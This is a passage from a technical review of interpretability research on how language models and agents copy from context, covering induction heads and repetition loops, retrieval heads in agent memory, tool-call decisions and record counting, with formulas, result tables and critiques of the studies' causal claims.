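Two of the study's other experiments count against a simple copying explanation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote its messages under a decoding rule that penalized any token that would make the message resemble up to six recent ones. If copying recent messages caused the collapse, this rule should have widened the range of meanings. Instead, the average distance from the start of the conversation was 0.110, lower than the 0.144 under ordinary decoding. The model could still have copied older messages in its memory, but when the researchers removed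 the memory from another model, GPT-4-mini, its range of meanings also narrowed. Each experiment used one model and three runs per condition.

Token copying also doesn't easily explain a collapse in which the vocabulary keeps growing. A head that copies tokens should make the model repeat the same words, but these models expressed similar meanings in new words. Concept induction heads would explain this better, but the researchers selected heads by prefix matching alone and didn't measure concept copying.

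### Does copying replace computation?

Kong and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from the head measurements, arguing that the output becomes computationally shallower as induction heads strengthen over a conversation. Their argument uses logical depth, a concept introduced by the physicist Charles Bennett, which is roughly the time that a short program needs to generate an object. In their account, induction heads reduce this depth because they replace extended computation, such as reasoning from premises to a new conclusion, with quick retrieval of a pattern.

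The replay doesn't test whether retrieval replaces reasoning. It measured attention and logits, which don't measure logical depth or how much reasoning went into a message. The conversations also had no problem to solve, so it is unclear what reasoning the retrieval would have replaced. A transformer runs every token through the same layers whether it copies the token or works it out, so copying doesn't shorten the computation for a single token. Copying could still lead a model to skip steps it would otherwise have written out, but showing this requires a task with known steps.

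The study's supplement more cautiously describes the heads as a plausible pathway by which earlier continuations return. The researchers also report that steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from agreeing with others cut a measure of this tendency by 58 percent but left the collapse unchanged. This weakens one rival explanation, that the tendency to agree causes the collapse, but it is not direct evidence that induction heads cause it.

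### Two routes to the same loop

Loops in ordinary generated text are easier to study because they are exact. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define a loop as a text in which, from some position $T$ onward,

$$w_t = w_{t+n} \quad \text{for all } t \ge T,$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $n$ is the length of the repeated sequence. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences written by people and let it continue with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The model ended up in a loop 82 percent of the time.

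For each loop, the researchers built a second prompt containing only the repeated sequence, written twice. The model continued this prompt with the same loop, so they could compare spontaneous repetition with repetition prompted by examples while the output stayed the same.

In the spontaneous loops, the model's predictions had high probabilities from the start. In the prompted loops, the probabilities started much lower and rose steeply once the sequence had occurred twice. To compare the heads, Mahaut and Franzon trained a readout that translates a head's output into token predictions, then checked whether each head favoured the next token of the loop or the most likely token that would break it.

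Two heads, in layers 4 and 9, supported both the spontaneous and the prompted loops. A head in layer 8 supported the spontaneous loops but worked against the prompted ones, and a head in layer 10 was active only in the prompted ones. Overall, support for the spontaneous loops was spread over many heads, and no head notably worked against them. In the prompted loops, most heads had little effect, a few supported the loop, and a growing number worked against it as the repetition continued.

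The two shared heads became active later in the spontaneous loops, around when the text contained two copies of the sequence. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that one mechanism produces the first few repeats, which a second mechanism then uses as examples to copy.

Sampling from several likely tokens, instead of always taking the most likely one (greedy decoding), also affected the two kinds of loop differently. In one spontaneous case, the model repeated a download notice for a Mortal Kombat film under greedy decoding. With a little randomness it repeated a notice for a Justice League film, and with more it wrote ordinary prose. When the prompt already contained the Mortal Kombat notice twice, the model kept repeating it at all three levels of randomness.

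The study supports the view that a loop can have more than one internal cause, but it doesn't establish what any single head contributes. The researchers trained the readout to predict the model's final output, so a head can score well because its output contains information about the next token, even if later layers don't use it. They didn't remove any heads or test them for induction. The distinction was weaker in the smallest model, Pythia-70M, which relied on the same two heads in both conditions. The pattern in Pythia-6.9B resembled that of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but the researchers ran the 6.9B model at reduced precision and treat the result with caution.

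### Removing induction heads from a looping model

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) ran the missing ablation in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*. They took 100 texts in which Llama-3.1-8B had fallen into a loop under greedy decoding, and had the model regenerate each one from the point where it began to repeat, with some heads disabled. They chose the heads by their prefix-matching scores on random tokens.

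Disabling the top 3 percent of heads, 31 out of 1,024, sharply reduced the number of looping texts. This is the most direct evidence that induction heads help cause loops. But disabling randomly chosen heads also reduced looping somewhat, and disabling more than 3 percent of the induction heads brought some of the repetition back. The researchers concluded that many heads contribute and that it is hard to single out those responsible.

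The same ablation damaged the model in other ways. In Crosbie and Shutova's "X H X H" labelling task, with ten examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy fell by 77 percentage points on patterned sequences and rose by about 15 points on unpatterned ones. The test contained equal numbers of both, so overall accuracy fell by about 31 points. Part of the damage was a shift towards labelling sequences as unpatterned. The researchers also saw broken output as they removed more heads, and broken output could lower a count of loops even if the ablation had no specific effect on copying.

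The experiment suggests that some of these 31 heads help Llama-3.1-8B loop under greedy decoding. It doesn't show that they help by copying, because Doan and colleagues, like Crosbie and Shutova, selected heads by prefix matching alone. The heads were also off from the first repeated token onward, so the result doesn't show whether they help the model start a loop, stay in one, or both.

### Repetition neurons

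Attention heads aren't the only components that affect loops. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, studied neurons in the feed-forward networks of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each neuron $n$ they computed

$$\Delta_n = \bar a_n - a_n,$$

where $a_n$ is the neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before a loop begins and $\bar a_n$ its average over the 30 tokens after. They did this over 1,000 looping texts for each model. A few neurons had very large differences, and the researchers call these repetition neurons. In Gemma-2B, the strongest ones became more active as the loop went on.

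Setting repetition neurons to zero at the start of a loop reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent with the best settings. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had a smaller effect. The model's text stayed grammatical, so general damage is a less likely explanation here than it is for the heads. Hiraoka and Inui estimate from these figures that repetition neurons account for roughly 30 percent of the problem, and they leave the cause of the rest open.

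They also increased the neurons' activity in texts that hadn't looped. In one example, Gemma-2B, writing about kitchen sinks, finished its current sentence as before and then began to repeat sentences from earlier in the text, including some it had written before the intervention. This looks more like a general push to copy than a preference for particular words. Activating random neurons also caused many loops, though fewer, so disturbing a model is enough to make it repeat itself. Such disturbance might also explain why loops returned when Doan and colleagues disabled too many heads.

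If induction heads drive these neurons, the neurons should mostly be in the same layers as the heads or in later ones. In Gemma-2B, the two groups shared some layers, but the heads were most concentrated in layer 14 and the neurons in layer 18, the last. In Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B, the match was weak.

Doan and colleagues looked for a connection between induction heads and repetition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by disabling them separately and together. Disabling repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered the share of patterned sequences labelled correctly by 38 to 68 percentage points, and disabling induction heads lowered it by 53 to 77 points. With both disabled, it fell by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks. The researchers infer that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026),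 a survey, treats this order as established. However, the results don't establish it, because disabling both could also have a larger effect if the heads and neurons worked in parallel. A better test would disable the heads and check whether the neurons still become active.

For practical use, Doan and colleagues recommend disabling repetition neurons in the middle layers. This reduced looping and lowered the model's score on the "X H X H" task by only about 4 points. Disabling neurons in the last layers cut looping by up to 40 percent but made the model much worse at translation. A model can therefore loop less while keeping most of its ability to recognize patterns in the prompt, which makes it less likely that looping and pattern recognition depend on exactly the same components.

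### Repetition features

In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They strengthened features one at a time in three models and scored the text each model then wrote for repeated words. They counted a feature as a repetition feature if the score reached 0.4.

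The table gives average scores for layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B when the researchers either changed all the repetition features they found there or activated the same number of common features.

| Type of question | Unchanged | Common features activated | Repetition features activated | Repetition features deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for lists | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Academic | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
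| Simple factual | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

The score rose so much after activation partly because the researchers had chosen features that raise it. Deactivation is better evidence of what the features normally do. It made a clear difference only for questions that ask for lists, where the unchanged model repeated itself most. The comparison with common features covers only activation. The score counts repeated single words, so text that isn't looping can also raise it.

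None of this identifies the upstream heads, because a feature describes the residual stream at one layer, and attention heads and feed-forward networks in any earlier layer could have contributed to it.

### Induction head toxicity

*Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim about heads. According to the summary in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, induction heads become "toxic" when they dominate the output logits and leave the other heads little influence. The probability then concentrates on the repeated token, and the model keeps reproducing the same pattern. Shuxun Wang, the first author, later withdrew a second version of the paper, dated December 2025.

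The proposed remedy, induction head descaling, weakens the heads without removing them. A simple version would multiply their contribution to the logits by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$z = \gamma\, z_{\text{induction}} + z_{\text{other}},$$

where $\gamma = 0$ is the same as ablation if one ignores effects through later layers. Suppose the induction heads add 6 to the logit of a repeated word, while everything else in the model favours a new word by 3. The repeated word is then ahead by 3 and has a probability of 95 percent if these are the only candidates. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the two words are level, so a model that samples would leave the loop about half the time.

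The arithmetic would be the same for any component that added 6 to the logit. If descaling induction heads reduces loops, researchers would need to compare it with descaling other heads that affect the logits equally to show that the effect is specific to induction heads. Random heads are a weak control because most contribute little to the repeated token. Descaling would also have to preserve the model's ability to use examples, which Doan and colleagues found collapsed when they disabled the heads completely.

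Induction heads could also dominate during a loop because of the loop itself. Every repeat gives an induction head another match to attend to, so its contribution should grow even if something else started the repetition. In Mahaut and Franzon's spontaneous loops, the heads that were also involved in prompted loops became active only after the text contained two copies of the repeated passage, which is consistent with this explanation.

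### From looping text to agent transcripts

There is evidence that induction heads help cause loops in generated text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small set of heads with high prefix-matching scores contributes to repetition under greedy decoding, along with other heads and feed-forward neurons. This does not establish induction heads as the main cause, because random ablations also reduced looping, and spontaneous loops in Pythia-1.4B involved many heads at once.

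Applying even the limited claim to agents requires several assumptions. In a looping text, each copy directly follows the last, but in an agent transcript, new tool results and reasoning usually separate two identical calls. Harnesses also often use sampling instead of greedy decoding, and sampling changed or ended some of the spontaneous loops in Pythia-1.4B.

The effect of a first occurrence may also differ. In generated text, each copy of a sentence makes the next one more likely, but in DeLoop the record of a call made a repeat less likely. The record of a call can show that a task is done, which a sentence in a continuing text doesn't do in the same way.

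Induction heads are a more plausible cause once a transcript contains several identical calls, because it then resembles Mahaut and Franzon's prompted loops. The format of the calls may also matter. *France or Spain or Germany or France* found that induction heads in Llama-2-7B attended most strongly to a repeated item when the later phrase had the same surface form as the earlier one. An agent that writes the same command in the same format every time would produce such matches, but stronger attention to an earlier command does not prove that the head caused the agent to repeat it.

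## Do agents copy from tool results and stored memories, or process them?

An agent often needs information from earlier text, such as a tool result or a stored record of a past task. For example, if a search returns `ticket 48213, due 6 March, open`, the agent can repeat the ticket number in its next call, use the result to choose `escalate` as its next tool, or conclude that the ticket is overdue.

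A copy head could supply the ticket number by itself. It could also supply the name `escalate`, which appears in the agent's list of tools, but something else has to select that name over the others. The word "overdue" isn't in the tool result. Evidence that an agent copies ticket numbers therefore doesn't show that it copies its conclusions.

### Two scores for retrieval heads

Before an agent can use a result, it has to find it among thousands of other tokens. Retrieval heads do this. Wenhao Wu and colleagues introduced the term in 2024, using a test that hides a short fact, the needle, in a long irrelevant text and asks a question about it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, give the original score for a head $h$ as

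$$\text{copy-paste score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap a|}{|a|},$$

where $a$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that the head copies. A head counts as copying a token if, when the model writes that token, the head's largest attention weight is on the same token in the needle. If the needle has ten tokens and this happens for six of them, the score is 0.6.

The score counts a head's attention only when the attended token matches the one the model writes. But it doesn't measure how much the head adds to that token's logit, so a head could score well while other heads did the copying.

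Zhang and colleagues objected that the score misses heads that find relevant text without repeating it. In their query-focused score, the model reads a set of passages and then a question $q$:

$$\text{query-focused score}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\;\sum_{j \in D^*} a^{h}_{ij}.$$

Here $D^*$ contains the tokens of the relevant passages, and $a^{h}_{ij}$ is the head's attention from token $i$ of the question to token $j$. The score is the average share of the question tokens' attention that goes to the relevant passages. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so the score doesn't depend on copying.

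Suppose the question is "Is Harlow's ticket overdue?" and the answer is "yes". No head can get a copy-paste score, because "yes" isn't in the tool result. A head that attends to "due 6 March" would still get a high query-focused score, whatever information it passed on.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two scores pick out mostly different heads. Zhang and colleagues computed their own score from 70 questions about long chat histories, and only 8 of the model's 1,024 heads ranked in the top 32 on both scores. The scores are still related, since two random sets of 32 heads would share one head on average.

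Removing the 32 heads with the highest query-focused scores made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Removing the top 32 by copy-paste score did much less damage, even though that score comes from the same test. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism, but one possible explanation is that a model must find a passage before it can copy it. If many heads can copy the needle once the model has found it, losing some of them matters less.

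The researchers had changed both the score and the texts used to compute it. To separate the two effects, they chose 16 heads each way and used the heads' attention to rank passages from chat histories by relevance. In Qwen2.5-7B, heads chosen by copy-paste score found 70.7 percent of the relevant passages. Heads chosen by the query-focused score found 79.7 percent when the researchers computed it on needle texts, and 83.2 percent when they computed it on chat histories. Most of this improvement therefore came from changing the score. In Llama, the three figures were closer together (81.5, 83.4 and 85.6 percent).

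### Which heads read an agent's memory?

In *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for retrieval heads in agents that use stored memories. Each memory was a record of an earlier successful run. For a new task, the harness found the record with the most similar task description and put it into the prompt. The agents used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and worked in ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text environment with simulated science experiments.

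To choose the heads, the researchers collected tasks that an agent failed without a memory and completed with one. A language model compared the two runs, marked the step that made the difference and picked out the snippet of memory that supported it. Hong and colleagues then took the full prompt just before that step and measured each head's attention from its last token to the snippet. With $i$ as the last token and $K$ as the snippet, a head's score is

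$$\text{score}(h) = \sum_{\text{examples}}\;\sum_{j \in K} a^{h}_{ij}.$$

This score is similar to the query-focused score, but it uses a single token instead of the question. In both models, a few heads in the middle layers scored far higher than the rest.

The researchers then masked the top 10 heads in Qwen and the top 5 in Llama while the agents worked with unedited memories. In ALFWorld, these memories had raised Qwen's score from 45.5 to 70.9 percent and Llama's from 1.5 to 26.1 percent. Masking the top heads removed much of the memories' benefit in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, while masking the same number of random heads had only a minor effect.

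This is rare causal evidence about particular heads in agents that act over many steps. It shows that the agents depended on these heads, but it's less clear that they did so for memory. The heads may also attend to the user's instruction or the latest observation, and masking would disrupt that too. The agents had a memory in every masked run. Masking the same heads in an agent without one would show how much of the damage is specific to memory. Random heads would make a better comparison if they came from the same layers.

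### What the agents attended to when they failed

Hong and colleagues next measured which parts of a memory the heads attended to. They split each memory into segments, one for each step of the earlier run, containing an observation, a thought and an action. For segment $\ell$ and step $t$ of the new run, they computed

$$C_{\ell,t} = \frac{n_t}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H}\;\sum_{j \in \bar s_\ell} a^{h}_{ij},$$

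where $H$ is the set of five top-scoring heads, $i$ is the last token before the agent writes step $t$, and $\bar s_\ell$ is the segment without its observation. The prompt length $n_t$ corrects for the growth of the transcript. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 40-token segment would get 40/1,000 of it in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 40/5,000 in a prompt of 5,000, but $C$ would be 40 in both cases.

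To test whether these values reflect usefulness, the researchers ranked the segments in Qwen's memories by their highest value at any step. Deleting the top 20 percent clearly lowered performance, while deleting the bottom 20 percent had little effect. The heads therefore attend to text that the agent needs. But $C$ adds up attention over all the tokens in a segment, so longer segments tend to get higher values, and deleting them may remove more text. The test also can't show how the agent used a segment, because deleting it would hurt performance whether the agent copied it or interpreted it.

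The researchers sorted failures into three types by comparing the segment the agent should have used with the ones it attended to. In an ALFWorld run of the first type, "attended but wrong", the agent should have heated a mug with the microwave. It attended to the segment with the heating action but wrote `open microwave 1`. The segment also contained a misleading phrase about opening the microwave. The agent may have copied that phrase or misunderstood the whole segment. A single attention value for the segment doesn't show which happened.

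In a "missed" failure, the agent gives the relevant segment little attention. One agent had been following its memory step by step, but its attention dropped at the segment with the instruction to put the bread on countertop 2, and it went to countertop 1 instead.

The researchers call an agent "distracted" when irrelevant segments draw its attention. One agent that should have picked up a bar of soap went to a sink instead, and the segment it had attended to most strongly contained the action it wrote. This failure looks the most like copying. A copy head attending to the wrong segment would produce this output, but so would an agent that had decided to go to the sink for other reasons.

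Hong and colleagues used these types to repair the memories. They gave the failed run and the attention values to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model, which rewrote the segments. It corrected misleading text, made missed segments more prominent and added warnings to distracting ones. It also shortened segments that successful agents had barely attended to. The harness kept a change only if the agent did well enough when it reran the task. They did all of this on training tasks, before the final test.

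The table shows the results. In the third column, Gemini edited the memories after an analysis of the text alone.

| Agent and benchmark | One fixed example, no memory | Unedited memory | Edited from text alone | Edited with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 45.52 | 70.90 | 77.61 | 81.34 |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 29.38 | 67.69 | 67.98 | 77.20 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 60.12 | 51.04 | 57.76 | 63.86 |
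| Llama, ALFWorld | 1.49 | 26.12 | 37.31 | 47.76 |
| Llama, ScienceWorld | 34.97 | 76.18 | 80.33 | 83.74 |
| Llama, WebShop | 52.10 | 41.45 | 54.90 | 63.26 |

Qwen's score on ALFWorld rose from 70.90 to 81.34, and text-only editing accounts for 6.7 of those 10.4 points. The version with attention scored higher than the text-only version in all six cases, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. The text-only version also left out the second stage of editing, so Gemini had one fewer chance to analyze the failure. Giving Gemini shuffled attention values would have been a fairer control. On Qwen's ALFWorld tasks, the method's advantage came mainly from the missed and distracted failures. Another method, which summarizes past runs without using attention, did better on memories that were attended but wrong, perhaps because misleading text can be spotted just by reading it.

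Hong and colleagues' study doesn't show that these agents copy from memory, because they chose heads by where the heads attend and didn't measure whether those heads raise the logits of the attended tokens. Their matrix also leaves out the observations, which are long and vary greatly in length, so it covers how agents use recorded thoughts and actions but not recorded tool results.

Simple copying would often fail in these tasks. If a memory contains `heat mug 2 with microwave 1` and the new task is to heat an egg, the agent can copy the verb and the appliance but has to replace the mug. The masked heads could have supported either the copying or the replacement.

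### Repeating an identifier

When a transcript contains several names or numbers, a head must attend to the right one before it can copy it. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this step in Qwen3-8B-Base. They used 100 names and five short prompt templates, such as "Here is a fact: Orwell is my friend" followed by a question about the friend's name.

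The researchers first stopped all the other words in the prompt from attending to the name. The final position, where the model starts its answer, could still attend to the name and to everything else. They blocked attention by setting the chosen weights to zero after the softmax. This left the other weights in that step unchanged, whereas attention knockout changes them.

Even when the final position could attend to the name, the model often failed to copy it. Almost half the time it named the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". This fits Feucht and colleagues' distinction between copying tokens and carrying a meaning. If an agent did the same in a tool call, a database search for "George" might miss a record filed under "Orwell".

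Two of the templates produced many completely wrong answers. One of them listed an apple, a mouse, a name and a flute, and asked which was a person's name. With "Nobel" as the name, the model answered "Mouse". He and colleagues found that the final position now gave the name much less attention in the late layers. When they reset this attention to its original value in every head, almost all the answers again named the right person, so the other words had been helping to direct attention to the name.

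Those words mostly didn't carry the name. When the researchers instead blocked the final position from attending to the name, nearly all the answers were wrong. The main exception was when a closely related description followed the name. The model sometimes recovered "Einstein" from "a physicist", but adding "a human" or a false profession hardly helped.

The copying itself happened in the second half of the model's 36 layers, mainly around layer 20 and near the end. The earlier layers couldn't extract the name when only they had access to it. But letting the other words attend to the name in just layers 5 and 6 restored much of the exact copying. In the ticket example, the words around 48213 could help a late head attend to that number rather than 59107. This is a prediction, because He and colleagues tested groups of layers on short prompts without tools and did not measure single copy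 heads.

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, looked for traces of reused values in real agent runs. Their agent ran Qwen3-32B on the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They counted a tool call as dependent on an earlier one if its arguments contained at least four consecutive characters from the earlier call's result. For example, `escalate(ticket=48213)` depends on the search that returned 48213.

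A linear probe trained to detect these dependencies from the residual stream at the end of the two calls reached an AUROC of 0.869 over 1,129 pairs of calls. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen dependent pair above a randomly chosen independent one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe given only the order of the calls reached 0.792, so much of this performance came from simple regularities. A probe given the tool names and the distance between the calls reached 0.823, and adding the residual stream raised this by 0.041.

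Sun and Kazakov then asked whether the probe was detecting the values themselves. When they replaced an identifier in a tool result with another valid one and let the agent continue, the dependency graph the probe recovered hardly changed. When they replaced a whole result with an empty one, the graph changed in 53 percent of runs. They concluded that the model represents which call depends on which separately from the particular values. The contrast is suggestive, but an empty result is a much bigger change than a new identifier, and only 32 of the 120 swaps involved a field that a later call would use. The contrast also appeared on a second benchmark, where they held the agent's later calls fixed.

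Patching had little effect. In 80 pairs of runs, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at an earlier call with its state from a run with a different dependency. The probe's output at a later call shifted by at most 0.008, and the agent's actual next call never changed. Patching Llama-3.3-70B gave the same outcome. The information about dependencies is present and persists through the run, but nobody has shown that it guides the agent. The probe reads the later call at its end, when the arguments are already there, so it may partly be detecting a match that copying has just produced.

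### Choosing the next tool

An agent first has to decide whether to call a tool. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied this decision in Qwen3-8B, which opens every tool call with a special marker. They built 500 pairs of coding prompts that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when given a verb like "write" and answered in text when given one like "discuss". They kept only pairs in which the verb made this difference.

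Using 300 of the pairs, the researchers averaged the difference between the residual-stream vectors at the end of the two prompts in layer 24,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{k=1}^{300}\bigl(x_k^{\text{write}} - x_k^{\text{discuss}}\bigr).$$

On the other 200 pairs, adding this tool-call vector to the "discuss" prompts made the model call a tool every time, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts stopped every call. The vector also worked in customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, with 16 to 43 tools and transcripts of up to 15,690 tokens. Adding it there produced a call at 70.0 percent of the points where the model would have replied in text, and subtracting it stopped 36.7 percent of calls. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

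These results are causal, and they held to varying degrees in six other models. Gong and colleagues tested only whether the model calls a tool, not which tool it chooses or whether the arguments are right.

Part of the mechanism may be copying. The prompt contained a template for the format of a tool call, and without it the model almost never called a tool. When the model was about to call one, three heads in later layers attended more to this template and raised the logit of the opening marker. Such templates usually include the marker, so the heads could be copying it, but Gong and colleagues measured attention to the template as a whole, so we can't tell whether they are. Copying wouldn't explain whether the model calls a tool, because both prompts in a pair contained the same template. The verb "discuss" activated features that suppressed the call, so the outcome depended on what the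 user was asking for.

In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) examined how models choose between tools, using tests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model receives several tool definitions and a request that calls for one of them. Chen measured how much attention Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each definition just before answering. In 80 percent of 198 failures, the correct tool had received the most attention, compared with 21 percent expected by chance. Chen concluded that in these failures the models usually find the right tool but don't choose it.

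That finding is correlational, and many of the failures may come from the test procedure. Chen scored each tool name in turn and took the most likely one as the model's choice. The models chose correctly 78.0 percent of the time this way, compared with 92.9 percent when they wrote the call themselves. Chen also averaged attention over all heads, so the few heads that affect the choice could have attended to the wrong tool while the others attended to the right one.

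The causal evidence comes from adding a constant to the attention scores for the correct tool's definition. With a constant of 8, this corrected 90.9 percent of the failures and made only 2.7 percent of the correct choices wrong. Moving the correct definition to the front of the list corrected 18.2 percent of the failures. Adding 8 multiplies the weight of every token in the definition by about 2,981 relative to the rest of the prompt, before the softmax rescales the weights. The experiment shows that attention can determine the choice, but a change this large is weak evidence of how the models normally choose.

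The boosted definition included the tool's name, so copy heads could have produced the improvement by copying that name. To test this, Chen boosted the description without the name. This still corrected 43.9 percent of the failures, which copying the name can't easily explain. But it also made 38.7 percent of the correct choices wrong, and overall accuracy fell from 78.0 to 57.4 percent. The meaning of a description can evidently influence the choice, but this test doesn't show how much of the original improvement came from copying.

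The constant also affected tool choice and arguments differently. When the models wrote whole calls themselves, a constant of 2 corrected two-thirds of the wrong tool names with little damage. But when the arguments were counted too, it broke as many calls as it fixed. This makes sense, because the definition of `escalate` doesn't contain the ticket number that the call needs as an argument.

### Drawing a conclusion from a result

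In the tests by Gong and Chen, the right decision mostly followed from the user's request and the list of tools. By contrast, an agent choosing between `escalate` and `close` has to use a tool result, in this case whether the due date has passed. Both researchers also tested longer conversations that contained earlier results, but there they intervened on the model's vectors or its attention without changing the content of the results.

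Sun and Kazakov did change results, but they count a dependency only when the later call reuses a string from the earlier one. Their method can therefore detect a reused identifier but not a conclusion the agent drew from a result. If the agent counts the open tickets and passes on the total, or escalates a ticket because its date has passed, the two calls may share no string, and the method then misses the dependency.

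The empty results come closest to testing whether an agent takes account of what a tool returned. The agent had to change its plan, which could mean it understood that the search had found nothing. But an empty result also contains no identifier to copy into the next call, so an agent that relied on copying would also have to do something different. A result with the same ticket number and a later due date would separate these explanations, because the agent could still copy the number.

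## Is copying an earlier result part of reasoning or a substitute for it?

An agent that draws a conclusion from tool results usually has to copy something from them. Suppose a customer wants a pump and a valve for no more than 60 euros. One search returns a pump at 38.50 and another returns a valve at 17.25. To reach the total of 55.75, the agent has to copy both prices exactly, because one wrong digit would make the total wrong even if the addition were correct. Copying is part of the reasoning here because the agent uses the copied prices in a further computation.

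The customer then asks for a larger valve, and a new search returns a price of 24.00. The total is now 62.50, which is over the budget. If the agent copies the old total of 55.75 from its own earlier message, copying has become a substitute for the calculation.

A copy head could supply the digits in both cases. The cases differ in whether the copied value still applies and whether the model computes anything with it. The output alone can mislead, since 55.75 would have been the right answer if the order hadn't changed. Even after the change, the agent might have copied the wrong input, the old valve price, and redone the sum with it. Something similar may have happened when the model in Serval's experiment continued from a planted false count.

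### Counting records in a long text

In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model can copy items as a step towards an answer. They scattered records such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" through essays by Paul Graham and asked models how many records there were. The models either answered directly or reasoned first, typically by listing the records they found.

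Models that answered directly, without reasoning first, were reliable only when there were few records. In passages of 1,000 tokens, their median accuracy across 12 models or pairs of related models was 100 percent with three records, 30 percent with ten and zero with twenty. Across all passages of up to 20,000 tokens, reasoning first raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

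The researchers then looked inside Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using passages of about 10,000 tokens. When these models answered directly, some heads spread their attention over many records at once, just before the model wrote the number. Shan and colleagues call this broad retrieval and score it as

$$B_h = \frac{M_h\, e^{H_h}}{N},$$

where $M_h$ is the share of head $h$'s attention that goes to records, $N$ is the number of records, and $H_h$ is the entropy of the way the head divides that attention among them. The term $e^{H_h}$ works as an effective number of records. If a head gives 60 percent of its attention to ten records in equal parts, $e^{H_h}$ is 10 and the score is 0.6. If the same 60 percent goes to a single record, $e^{H_h}$ is 1 and the score is 0.06.

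When the models reasoned first, certain heads attended to one record at a time, and just before the model wrote each list item, that record was the one the item would repeat. This is targeted retrieval, and its score is the share of a head's attention that goes to that record. In one passage with ten records, about 90 percent of the attention that a head in Qwen3-8B gave to records went to the correct next one.

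To test whether the models needed these heads, the researchers chose them using one set of passages and tested their removal on another. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from each layer. For direct answers, removing 32 broad-retrieval heads from Qwen changed its count by an average of 54.5 percent of the true number, compared with 4.0 percent for random heads. In Gemma, removing six heads changed the count by 24.7 percent, compared with 6.0 percent for random heads.

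The next table gives the results for targeted retrieval. The figures are increases in the failure rate, in percentage points.

| Model and heads removed | Next record, targeted heads | Next record, random heads | Final count, targeted heads | Final count, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 128 | 60 | 10 | 100 | 36.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, 6 | 80 | 6.7 | 100 | 56.7 |

The effect on the next record is large and fairly specific, but it was measured on only ten test cases per model, and 128 heads are about 11 percent of all the heads in Qwen. The final count is harder to interpret because the heads stayed off for the rest of the output, and removing random heads also caused many wrong counts. The contrast in Qwen was clearer with 64 heads removed. Every final count was wrong with the targeted heads removed, while 86.7 percent were right with random heads removed. But even then, Qwen still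 found the next record in at least nine of the ten cases, so the damage must have come later in the output.

Shan and colleagues selected the heads by attention alone, so these heads may locate the record while others copy the city and the score.

There is better evidence that, by the time the models answered, they relied on the list they had copied into their reasoning and no longer needed the original records. After the reasoning was finished, the researchers erased the model's internal vectors either at the original records or throughout the reasoning. Erasing the vectors at the original records made no difference to the final count, which was right 97 percent of the time in Qwen and 70 percent in Gemma. Erasing them throughout the reasoning reduced these figures to 1 and 15 percent.

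That result alone doesn't prove that the models counted, because many of the lists were numbered. A model that has just written "10." next to the last city can copy the 10. Shan and colleagues also asked for bulleted lists with thinking mode turned off. Qwen produced a complete list and the right total for 297 of 300 passages, and Gemma did so for 229. Bullets don't contain the total, so in these cases the model had to work it out from the list.

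They also tried to change a model's place in an unnumbered list, for example by replacing the internal vectors at the fifth item with those from the sixth. If the vectors track the model's progress, it should then go on to the seventh record. Across such swaps, Qwen skipped ahead in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers put back the item's own vectors as a control, Qwen skipped ahead in none of the trials and Gemma in two. The researchers describe the vectors as counter states, but they acknowledge that the vectors also carry the record's content. A model could skip ahead simply because it looks for whatever follows that record in the passage.

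Copying records one at a time can fail at any lookup. In passages of 20,000 tokens with five records, Gemma-4-E4B was right 43.3 percent of the time when it reasoned first and 33.3 percent when it answered directly. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the figures were 100 and 36.7 percent. An agent that lists open tickets before counting them would probably also benefit while its transcript is short, then lose much of that benefit as the transcript grows, though the study didn't involve tools.

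### A false statement against a remembered fact

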